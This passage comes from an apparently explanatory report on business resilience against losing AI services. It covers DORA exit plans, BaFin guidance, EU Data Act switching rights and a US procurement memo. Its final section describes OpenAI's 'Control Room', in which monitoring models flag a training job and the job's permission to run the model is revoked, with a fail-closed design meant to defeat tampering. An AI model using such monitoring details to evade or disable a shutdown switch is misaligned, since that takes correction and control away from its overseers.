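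Firms could protect themselves more cheaply against the failure of single sellers by sharing a reserve team. Suppose 50 offices each have a 5 percent chance of losing their AI service in a given year, and these losses are unrelated. A shared team large enough to staff six offices would be enough in about 99 years out of 100. But if all 50 offices lost AI at the same time, the team could staff only 12 percent of them, so sharing does little to protect firms against the loss of AI as a whole.

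A regulator can require firms to keep a larger reserve than they would pay for voluntarily. Insurers would presumably pass most of the cost on to their clients as higher premiums, which seems fair, since the reserve protects those clients too. Charging them for a reserve that mainly protects the rest of the economy is harder to justify, and there is a better case for funding that one through taxes.

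### Exit plans in European finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. It has applied since 17 January 2025 (Kocatepe, 2025, *Not every concentration is a risk*) and covers most insurers in the EU.

According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, a firm must consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace before signing a contract with it for a critical or important function. For each such function, the firm must also have an exit plan that lets it leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients, and it must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves. A supplementary regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires exit plans to be realistic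 and to account for unexpected termination and long interruptions.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, issued guidance in December 2025 on how these rules apply to AI. The guidance is not binding, but BaFin expects firms to include language models in their ordinary testing and supplier checks, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026).

DORA offers only partial protection against losing AI altogether. It requires a firm to be able to move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house, but lets the firm choose which. An insurer could therefore plan to switch from one AI company to another without ever checking whether its clerks could do the work.

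Many firms don't have even that much. Only half of European financial institutions fully complied with DORA by the end of 2025, and 38 percent had postponed their target to 2026, according to figures from The Next Web in cloudmagazin (2026). *The First Year of DORA* (Schmeisser, 2026) reports that many contracts between German firms and technology suppliers lack an exit plan, though Schmeisser's company sells software for writing such plans. Not every missing plan is a violation, because DORA requires them only for critical or important functions. BaFin's inspectors have also found outdated or untested recovery plans, according to Thomas Murray (2026). FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* describes services that a firm may legally terminate but that are "operationally immovable".

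DORA also gives European supervisors some power over the suppliers. *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026) reports that they designated 19 suppliers as critical in 2025. The list included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds many firms use to reach AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. That penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that only rejects the supervisors' recommendations.

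For that case, Article 42 allows national authorities, as a last resort, to make financial firms stop using a critical supplier's service temporarily. The authorities must consider whether this would endanger the firms' operations and must give the firms time to use their exit plans. The strongest power in the law therefore depends on plans that many firms haven't written or tested.

The European Commission proposed amendments to DORA on 19 November 2025, mainly to how firms report incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the text.

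### The right to switch

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud services in every industry the right to switch providers. It probably covers most AI that companies sell as an online service. A provider may require no more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch, though they can still enforce a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

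A customer can take its data but not the provider's trade secrets, so an office that has paid to fine-tune a model may have to leave the fine-tuned model behind. The Act also doesn't cover the cost of testing the new model, which was most of the switching cost in the earlier example.

Governments can demand better terms as buyers. In an April 2025 memo, the White House told federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, for example by requiring portable data and models and clear prices. The memo excluded national security systems, so it didn't cover the classified networks where Claude was the only approved model a year later.

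None of these rules obliges an ordinary business to keep people who can work without AI.

### Stopping in 35 seconds

Stopping a model can be quick even when doing without it would be hard. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that halts the company's research models within 35 seconds, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests to run the model, the software checks its permission and refuses. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

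Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but the company has separate procedures for taking down the services its customers use. If it stopped one of those services just as quickly, the insurance office would have 35 seconds' warning, and its exit plan might take 90 days to solve the problem.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job it controls loses permission to run the model. This prevents anyone from keeping a dangerous model running by disabling the switch. In a service that people depend on, the same design would mean that every fault in the switch stopped the service. A switch that worked 99.9 percent of the time would stop it for almost nine hours a year. An office whose clerks could handle the urgent claims for a day would have little trouble with that, but a hospital that couldn't treat patients without AI would probably ask for a design that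 keeps the model running when the switch fails.
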